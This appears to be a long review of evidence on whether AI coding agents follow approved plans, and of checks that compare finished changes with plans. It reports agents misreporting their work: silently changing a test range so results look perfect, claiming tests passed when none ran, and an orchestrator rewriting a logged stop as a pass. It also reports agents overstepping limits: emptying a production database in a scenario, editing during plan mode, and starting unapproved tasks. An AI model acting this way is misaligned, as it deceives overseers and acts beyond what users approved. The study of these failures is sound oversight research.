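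The scenarios may also have affected the ratings. In one of the three scenarios for execution deviation, a user wants an app to stop creating two kinds of notification. The agent's plan includes a small program to delete the old notifications, which the agent says can be run later. A few minutes later, the agent runs a command that empties the entire production database. GPT-5.1 wrote this scenario from several real posts, so it isn't a documented incident. Participants who had never seen an agent depart from a plan would probably have rated it as more serious than a scenario in which the agent unexpectedly edits one extra file.

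The survey can't supply a rate per plan either, because participants reported whether a failure had happened many times, several times, once or twice, or never, but not how many tasks or plans they had approved. Combining it with the Reddit counts wouldn't help, because how often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with the share of participants who had experienced it. Memory is also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure when Mittal and colleagues first asked them to recall one without prompting.

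After a failure, participants most often changed their instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies they described. After an agent overreached, one participant compared all its changes with the original code, discarded them and made the fix by hand. The participant now checks every change before saving it to the project's history instead of relying on the agent's summary. Another tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope. These are the participants' own accounts, and nobody checked whether the new habits worked.

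### Edits before approval and departures after it

When users say "It ignored the plan," they can mean either that the agent edited code while it was still supposed to be planning, or that it waited for approval but then didn't build what the user approved.

In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a user of a February 2026 version reported asking the agent to revise a plan. The agent changed the code instead, although the tool was still in plan mode. A reply on Cursor's behalf called this a known issue affecting several models and setups, and suggested starting a new chat or explicitly asking for an update to the plan. The user tried both without success. A later reply acknowledged that plan mode doesn't reliably stay read-only, especially in long conversations, and gave no date for a fix.

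The thread contains one person's report, with steps to reproduce the problem but no log. Cursor's confirmation makes the report much better evidence that such edits happen than an ordinary complaint would be, but it doesn't establish how often they happen.

An edit made before the user approves a plan is a permission failure, not a departure from an approved plan, because none exists yet. Anyone can confirm the failure by finding an edit in the log with an earlier time than the approval. A harness can prevent it by withholding the editing tools and blocking shell commands that write to files until the user approves the plan.

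Withholding tools can't prevent an agent from departing from its plan after approval, because by then it needs permission to edit. To detect a departure, somebody has to compare the plan with the change and decide whether each difference matters. Counts of complaints should separate these departures from edits made in plan mode, before approval. Mittal and colleagues do put edits in plan mode in a separate category, role boundary violation, but its 52 reports can't serve as a count of premature edits because the category also includes agents that stepped outside an advisory role in other kinds of work.

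Premature edits can also make a plan look more accurate than it was, because the plan then partly reports work already done.

### Teams that write specifications

Some teams go further than a plan and have an agent draft a specification, which the agent then implements. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners of this method, eight of whom had built and released tools for it. They also analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public projects that keep specifications alongside the code.

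Many specifications contain a plan, although in principle they should leave the edits open. A language model judged a sample of 1,000 and found implementation detail in an estimated 77.6%. Of those, 75% (about 58% of all the specifications) named particular functions, classes, file paths, data structures or library versions. Developers said in interviews that they added such detail when they thought a task was too hard for the agent, or when it needed knowledge the agent couldn't work out for itself, such as how an internal service behaves. Two tools, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, produced 89% of the files in the sample, so the figures may not hold for other tools or for private projects.

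Most of the people interviewed reported mismatches between specifications and code, which Agarwal and colleagues divide into two kinds. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while carrying it out. One developer described an agent that "goes off the rails" and does things nobody requested. In specification decay, the agent may have followed the specification, but somebody later changes the code without updating the document. Their example is a specification that login sessions expire after 30 minutes. It would be drift if the agent built a 60-minute limit, and decay if the team later changed the limit to 60 minutes and left the document alone.

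Only drift means that the specification failed to predict what the agent would do. Decay matters to the next reader. An agent that follows an outdated specification, for example, could undo a change the team wanted. Agarwal and colleagues infer that detailed specifications decay sooner, because reorganising the code changes the names of functions and files but not the intended behaviour. They didn't measure this, but if they are right, the details most useful for predicting edits are also the first to go out of date.

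The developers who reported drift on Reddit blamed either the model or their own instructions, and responded by writing down conventions they had left unstated. Some of what they called drift may therefore have been an agent's reasonable guess about something the specification didn't cover. The interviews can't distinguish these guesses from departures from the specification, because Agarwal and colleagues recorded what people told them and did not compare individual specifications with the resulting code.

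Most of the interviewed developers who hadn't built such a tool also read specifications only in part, or had other agents review them. The people who read every specification in full typically worked in organisations where the whole team reviewed them, including product managers and senior engineers. In the public projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on individual lines of specifications. This is weaker evidence, since people may read a document without commenting or discuss it elsewhere.

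When users complain that an agent didn't build what they approved, they may not have read the whole plan. Suppose the eleventh step of a plan changes how the application stores passwords. A developer who read only the first five steps would be surprised by that change and might report that the agent departed from the plan, even though the agent followed it. Users can therefore report departures that didn't happen, and they can also miss real ones.

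Most participants nevertheless thought that agents worked more reliably from a specification, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same months. One team that had worked from specifications for months wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". In that team's comparison, working from specifications typically took about twice as long as prompting the agent directly and used two to three times as many tokens.

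Agarwal and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit of a specification comes from the developer having to decide what they want before the agent starts. They propose an experiment with three agents on the same task. The developer writes a specification and gives it to the first, writes one but withholds it from the second, and writes none for the third. If the first two did equally well, a specification could be worth writing even though giving it to the agent made no difference. The same could be true of plans, so a developer's satisfaction with plan mode is weak evidence that the agent follows its plans.

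The interviews can't give a rate of drift, because the participants were volunteers with a strong interest in the method and described what they remembered. It might be possible to measure one from the collection of files that Agarwal and colleagues released. Under OpenSpec, each change comes with a task list that often names the files involved, and the collection links 435,401 such mentions to the state of the project at the time. It also contains 5,979 pull requests (proposed changes that a project reviews before accepting them) that touched a specification, with a list of every file changed. Of these pull requests, 81.2% also changed code. A researcher could compare the files named in a task list with those changed in the corresponding pull request, but would have to use the task list as it stood before the work began. Agarwal and colleagues leave measuring drift to future research.

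### Plans that developers saved

The 85 plan files that Abubakar and colleagues found in public projects are closer to what a developer sees in plan mode. Their most common sections, on steps, files and tests, cover what a reader needs to forecast a change, though fewer than half of the plans contain all three. One plan, for a WordPress plugin, moves automated tests from one service to another in stages. It lists the configuration files involved and requires proof that the new tests work before anybody switches off the old ones. An observer could check the list of files and the order of the last two steps against the project's history.

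Only seven of these 85 files have revisions after their first commit (a saved set of changes). Abubakar and colleagues conclude that most of the files are temporary records of a task, not documents that a team maintains. Similarly, 81.5% of the specification files that Agarwal and colleagues studied have a single recorded commit. Both figures understate revision, because projects often merge several commits into one. Agarwal and colleagues' method also loses a file's earlier history when somebody moves the file, which OpenSpec does automatically at the end of each change.

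Unrevised plans are better for testing prediction, since nobody has rewritten them to match the code. But the agent may have revised a plan that has only one commit, because a developer may commit the plan and the code together when the work is finished. A researcher would have to find the plans that developers committed before the code, and there may be few among the 85 files.

The project histories also don't show who wrote the plans. Only 27 of the 85 files come from commits that name Claude or Cursor as a co-author, and Abubakar and colleagues caution that a missing credit doesn't mean a person wrote the file. They also can't tell whether an agent ever used a given plan, since some may be drafts that a developer saved by accident.

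Abubakar and colleagues call whether plan files affect outcomes the "most pressing" open question. They suggest comparing changes made with and without a plan in the project that has 66 plans, looking at how quickly the project accepted the changes and how often it later reversed them, while accounting for the author and the size of the change. But developers probably write plans for their harder tasks, which could make plans look harmful when they aren't. The comparison would also test whether planned work turns out better, not whether the plans were accurate forecasts. To test their accuracy, a researcher would need only the 46 plans that have a section on files and a list of the files each finished change touched.

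### One specification, two agents

Cases that document both the instructions and the result are more informative than complaints, because a reader can check where the agent departed from the instructions. Inguglia (2026), in *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, gave Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) the same seven-step specification on the same computer and compared their logs and results. The specification came from a person, so the case is evidence of how well agents follow instructions, not of how well they predict their own work.

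The agents had to test a search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. This meant adding 100 simulated signals to simulated detector noise, comparing the noisy data with a large set of predicted waveforms, called templates, and counting how many signals the search found. A signal counted as detected if its strength relative to the noise was above 8. Inguglia ran the experiment twice, first with very loud signals and then with instructions to use signals of strength 7 to 50.

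| | Specification | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: number of templates | under 1,000 | 3,399 | 3,396 |
| Run 1: signals detected, out of 100 | over 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Run 1: running time in minutes | under 30 | 3.4 | 15.9 |
| Run 1: departures without a report | – | 3 | 0 |
| Run 2: strength of the signals | 7 to 50 | 8 to 48 | 7 to 50 |
| Run 2: signals detected, out of 100 | – | 100 | 99 |

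The three unreported departures in the first run were all corrections. The specification used a setting that the template program didn't have, numbered the signal files 1 to 100 instead of 0 to 99, and required a data file without a header, although the first version had one. Both agents ran into all three problems. Claude Code fixed them and carried on without telling the operator. Codex reported each one, corrected the script and restarted that stage of the work. Inguglia attributes most of the difference in running time to these restarts.

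All three corrections were justified, since neither agent could have completed the task by following the specification exactly. The corrections did not affect the results, which were almost identical. An operator who compared only the final numbers would have had no reason to suspect that Claude Code had changed anything, and would probably have reused the faulty specification for the next job.

Both agents also missed the target of fewer than 1,000 templates by a wide margin. Inguglia attributes this to another line of the specification, which required the search to include very low frequencies and therefore to use many more templates. The agents followed the steps, but the author had misjudged what the steps would produce.

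Claude Code's change in the second run is harder to defend. It raised the lower limit for the signals from 7 to 8, the detection threshold, and didn't report it. With no signals below the threshold, the search was bound to find all or nearly all of them. Codex kept the limit at 7 and missed one signal, which came out at 7.97. Anyone who had read the specification and saw Claude Code's score of 100 out of 100 would have concluded that the search could find signals as weak as 7, though Claude Code had never tested any that weak.

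Inguglia considers the difference a matter of interpretation, not an error by either agent, because the instruction didn't explain how the range related to the detection threshold. Inguglia acknowledges that Codex's reading was more faithful. The range was clear enough for Codex to follow exactly, and Claude Code's change, unlike the corrections in the first run, was not a response to a problem.

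Codex also went beyond its instructions. In the first run, it stopped its own program because the program was recalculating every template for each of the 100 signals. It then rewrote the program to calculate each template only once, which cut the number of calculations from 339,600 to 3,396. A developer reading the specification would not have predicted the rewrite, but could have learned about it from the logs.

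The comparison covers one task, two runs and two products that use different models, so it can't establish that Claude Code usually hides its changes or that Codex usually reports them. The runs also started differently, because Codex first asked whether to carry out, summarise or review the document, and began only when the operator told it to proceed.

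## Checks that compare the finished change with the plan

Inguglia found Claude Code's unreported changes by comparing its logs with the specification, but few developers would do that after every task. Software can do part of the comparison if the plan lists its edits in a machine-readable format. The check measures whether the agent complied with its plan in a single run, and results from many runs can also be used to test how well plans predict what agents do.

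### Comparing the plan's files with the diff

When the developer approves the plan, the harness saves a copy and notes the current commit. The plan declares which files the agent will modify, add and remove. Once the agent finishes, the harness asks the version-control system for the diff, a list of every line that differs between the saved commit and the finished code. A program then subtracts each list of files from the other:

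unplanned edits = files in the diff − files in the plan

missing edits = files in the plan − files in the diff

In the discount example, the unplanned edits are `checkout.py` and `receipts.py`, and the missing edit is `cart.py`. Unplanned edits lower the plan's recall and missing edits lower its precision, so a team that kept these results could compute an F1 score for every plan. The program also has to account for new files, which Git leaves out of an ordinary diff until someone registers them. Otherwise, it could miss every file the agent created.

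Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Handbook*, built this comparison into a system for changing the code of agent harnesses. For each edit, a planning model records the target file, optionally the function, and the action (modify, add or remove). A rename counts as one removal and one addition. A separate agent then applies the plan, and the system compares the declared actions with the diff.

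The evaluation doesn't report how often the finished change matched the plan. The judges scored only the plans, for 60 change requests, and were told to ignore the final diff. A high match rate would have meant little anyway, because the planner writes out the exact old text and its replacement for every edit. The executing agent makes those substitutions without a shell or any way to list directories, so it has few opportunities to depart from the plan.

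Wang and colleagues' evaluation shows how much two models' plans for the same request can differ. It compared plans by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reference plans by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On the code of Codex, which has 2,267 source files, the F1 score between the plans' file lists was about 0.47 with either reference. For 37% of the requests, DeepSeek's plan shared no files with Opus 4.8's. On a harness with six source files, F1 was about 0.75. Giving DeepSeek a guide to the code, organised by what the harness does, raised all of these scores. In a large codebase, a developer would learn much more from a file list that matched the agent's later edits than from the request alone, because even another capable model often lists different files.

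Abubakar and colleagues recommend that tools provide sections for steps, files and tests by default, which would supply the file list the check needs.

### An audit of a workflow with file checks

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) reports how such a check performed in daily use. The workflow, built for Claude Code, has six stages: a decision record, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. A reviewing agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and the user approves it before the next stage begins. During execution, the main agent, or orchestrator, gives each task to a fresh executor agent with a list of the only files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the size and modification time of every file in the project folder with a record from the start of the round. If a file that no task declared has changed,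 the orchestrator is supposed to stop.

Abdo and Brom analysed nine features in seven projects, in which the agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and the check stopped the work four times.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks flagged | Work stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-storage software syncing the folder | 6 | 3 |
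| Orchestrator, at the authors' request or with their authorisation | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| Executor agent | 1 | 1 |

The executor's one undeclared change was a set of cache files left behind by a syntax check that nobody had asked for. That is a very good record, but the executor had been given a list of permitted files. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs, but in none when the prompt ended with a statement of what was in and out of scope. Telling the agent its limits probably explains some of the good behaviour, so the audit is better evidence that the agent follows limits than that it can predict its own actions.

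All of these departures were found during execution, the only stage with a file check. The reviewing agent raised most of its objections earlier. Of its 75 blocking findings, 35 concerned specifications, 18 task lists, 11 plans, 8 decision records and 3 execution. The 72 earlier findings were about possible faults in the documents, such as a test that nobody could run as written, but no one verified that the faults were real.

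The 11 flags undercount the undeclared changes because the orchestrator ran the checks and recorded the results itself. Abdo and Brom found other undeclared changes that it had recorded as clean. They also found that it had, at least three times, taken a new starting record that included changes made outside any task. In one project it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to rewrite the verdict as a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original verdict remained.

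The sample is small and unusual. Five of the nine features were books, a research dossier or papers, including the paper that reports the study. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code analyse logs that Claude Code had written. The study had no comparison group without the checks, and the surviving records aren't enough to recompute the result of each check.

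### Drift gates in specification tools

A drift gate compares code with its specification and blocks a commit if it finds certain mismatches. In *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026), every component has a file that lists its guarantees to other components and which of them it uses. The gate derives one map of the system from these files and another from the code. Four kinds of mismatch block the commit: a source file that belongs to no component, an undeclared dependency, code that uses another component's internals, and a dependency on a component with no stated guarantees. Other mismatches only produce a warning, including a declared dependency that the code never uses and guaranteed behaviour that no test covers.

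The gate is therefore stricter about extra work than about missing work. An agent that builds half a feature in the right place could pass with warnings. Grabowski illustrates the rules by adding discount codes to an invented online shop, but this example doesn't test them. His companion paper, *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), describes a working version that he developed and tested in agent runs on small tasks. Those runs can show that the software works, but not how often it would catch a real departure from the plan or block a sound change in a large project.

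*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) demonstrates drift detection on a single build with 26 acceptance criteria and states that this example can't support claims about effectiveness.

One drift detector does have accuracy figures. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) tested a system that grades how far a change departs from what the developer intended, on 118 changes that people had already graded. It did well at the extremes, with an F1 score of 0.89 for changes that matched the intent and 0.81 for major drift, but it correctly graded only 7 of 20 moderate cases and 9 of 25 significant ones. Most of its errors must have been near misses, because its weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human grades and penalizes larger errors more, was high (0.91). Such a detector could sort changes for review, but it would often be wrong if used as a gate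 that has to separate moderate from significant drift. The test set also contained similar numbers of each grade, so if most changes in a real project match the intent, a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false than in the test.

### What a list of files misses

An agent can edit exactly the files it declared and still make changes the developer didn't expect. Suppose it plans to edit `parser.py` to support dates written with slashes. It adds the support but also makes the parser silently skip any date it can't read. A check that only compares the edited files with the declared ones would pass, even though the second change could hide corrupt data for months.

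Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how much of a patch is unnecessary for the task. They took 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models and split each final patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. They undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

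On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded. Of all the extra edits, 61% were to test files, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building features, 58% of the extra edits were code. Many reviewers would welcome extra tests, but unneeded code can do harm. Of the unneeded code units that Goel and colleagues could probe, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on similar inputs.

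The developers' own patches had slightly more unneeded code on this measure, about 14%. Both figures are upper limits, because tests miss some of the behaviour that a fix is meant to provide. Goel and colleagues also used a stricter method that checked whether a unit changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's fix. By that method, the share of necessary code was 4.5 percentage points lower in the agents' patches than in the developers'.

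Checking a patch against a list of planned files would miss most of this code. Of the code units that the tests marked as unneeded, 57% were inside functions that the developer's fix had also touched. Those units would pass a check against the developer's own list of functions, and a list of files is coarser still. Goel and colleagues didn't compare the patches with plans, so some of the extra code may have been in an agent's plan from the start. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded units were debugging leftovers. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix, which suggests that a developer should look for it beside the planned edits.

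A diff can't show that the agent skipped a step if that step wouldn't have changed a file. If the plan says to look for other callers of a function, the diff may be the same whether or not the agent looked. When the plan names a command, such as running the billing tests, the harness's log can show whether the agent ran it, but a step like "consider edge cases" has no matching command. Agarwal and colleagues recommend turning acceptance criteria into tests that the agent must pass, which would catch skipped steps that lead to failing code.

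Commands can also have effects outside the repository, such as installing a package, sending a message or changing a database. The emptied production database in Mittal and colleagues' survey scenario would leave no trace in a diff. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a harness that checks each tool call. The agent declares the type of action, such as a read-only experiment, and the harness compares that with what happened to the files. In one example, a command declared read-only edited a test file. The harness checks effects because the text of a command can mislead. A command to delete a missing file does nothing, and a harmless-looking script can write anywhere. The harness also keeps its log where the agent can't edit it, which Abdo and Brom's workflow did not. Checking each call would reveal a file that the agent changed and later restored, but comparing files would still miss a change to a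 remote database.

### Checking the change by its meaning

A reviewer who has just read the plan may see in the code what the plan led them to expect. RETRACE, the system described in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by giving a model the finished patch and a record of the run with the bug report removed. It prompts the model to infer what problem the patch solves, then compares the answer with the real bug report and returns a verdict of same, partial or different.

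RETRACE also works in the other direction. It reconstructs the repair the agent intended from the bug report and the agent's investigation, without using the patch, and then checks whether the patch carries out that repair. This amounts to writing the plan after the change is finished. If either comparison fails, the agent receives a list of the differences and tries again.

RETRACE raised the number of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified from 281 to 316 out of 500 with GPT-5 mini, and from 379 to 397 with MiniMax M2.5. Asking the same models to review their own patches against the bug report, with a similar amount of computing, slightly lowered the number solved, to 274 and 370. On a test of 120 tasks with GPT-5 mini, the agent solved 60 without checking, 68 with either direction of checking alone, and 73 with both.

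Li, Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and results can differ considerably between runs, so the gain of 18 tasks with MiniMax M2.5 is less certain than the gain of 35 with GPT-5 mini. They counted solved tasks but did not measure how often the verdicts were right. The same model wrote and checked each patch, so the checker may share the agent's misunderstandings.

Developers could use the same method on an approved plan. A model that hasn't seen the plan would describe what the finished change does. A second step would compare that description with the plan and list anything the plan didn't mention and anything planned that the change doesn't do. In the date example, the description should mention that the parser now skips unreadable dates, which a list of files can't show. Nobody has tested this with plans, and it would have the same trouble with borderline cases as the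 drift detector.

### The agent's closing report

Most developers first learn what an agent did from its closing message. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) compared such messages with the record of what happened. He gave 14 combinations of model and harness a small repository and a one-line instruction. Each repository had a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden test. Every combination attempted each of six scenarios three times.

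Agents rarely took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most combinations never did so in 12 runs, and the worst two, Codex and Gemini CLI, did it twice each. The combinations differed far more when the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Claude Code never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Codex did so in all six runs. The harness also mattered, since Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six runs in Gemini CLI and in all six in another harness, OpenCode.

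Parikh also counted three faults by comparing the closing message with the log of commands: reporting that tests passed when the agent had run none, leaving out a destructive command, and saying almost nothing after editing files. Gemini CLI had at least one of these faults in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18. Most combinations had no faults, but if the runs were independent, a combination with none in 18 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 15%. The scenarios were built to tempt the agent, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

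These runs had no approved plans, so the study can't show whether agents admit departing from one. But it does show that a harness can check some claims in a closing report with fixed rules and no second model. Reports also sometimes contain information that file checks miss. In Abdo and Brom's audit, the scratch files and downloads that the executor had written outside the project folder were mentioned only in its reports.

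Asking the agent to check its own work has a similar limit. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every block of their final patch and drop any they couldn't. About two-thirds of the blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded code. An agent asked which of its edits went beyond the plan might likewise give an honest but incomplete list.

### What strict enforcement costs

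If a gate rejects every commit that touches a file missing from the plan's list, every change that gets through will stay within that list, much as an executor that issues steps in order guarantees their order. A high match rate under such a gate is no evidence that the agent knew in advance what it would do. The gate can still be useful to a developer who mainly wants to know which parts of the system are safe from change.

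A strict gate blocks justified deviations from the plan. If a failing test shows that `receipts.py`, which the plan doesn't list, applies the discount a second time, the agent can stop with the bug unfixed or compensate inside a permitted file, perhaps by halving the discount in `discounts.py` so that the two mistakes cancel out. The second option passes the gate but leaves worse code than editing `receipts.py` would have.

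A strict gate also encourages agents to pad their plans. An agent that declares twenty files will rarely touch an undeclared one, but a developer learns little from its plan. Counting planned edits that were never made, as well as unplanned ones, discourages this. Strict gates can also raise false alarms. Cloud-storage software caused three of the four stops in Abdo and Brom's audit, and after one of them Abdo and Brom told the agent to continue without asking at each step. Comparing the files' contents instead of their modification times would have avoided some of these alarms.

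Requiring the agent to revise its plan openly removes much of the conflict. When the test fails, the agent stops, adds `receipts.py` to the plan, gives the failing test as its reason, and waits for approval before it edits the file. The developer learns of the deviation while it is still easy to object, and the gate then compares the diff with the revised plan. The harness should keep the original plan to measure prediction and the latest approved plan to measure compliance.

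Developers would soon tire of frequent approval requests and might start approving them without reading them. Grabowski's design reduces these requests by requiring a person's approval in advance only for changes that are hard to reverse or that break a promise to other components. The agent can revise internal details alone. A similar rule for plans might let an agent add a test file freely but make it ask before changing how the application stores passwords.

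Open revision also works only if someone actually approves the changes. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the orchestrator asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took a vague reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them. The orchestrator edited the tasks and started them within two minutes, without asking the authors. They later ordered it to restore the original figures. The file check flagged the restoration but not the unapproved replacement.
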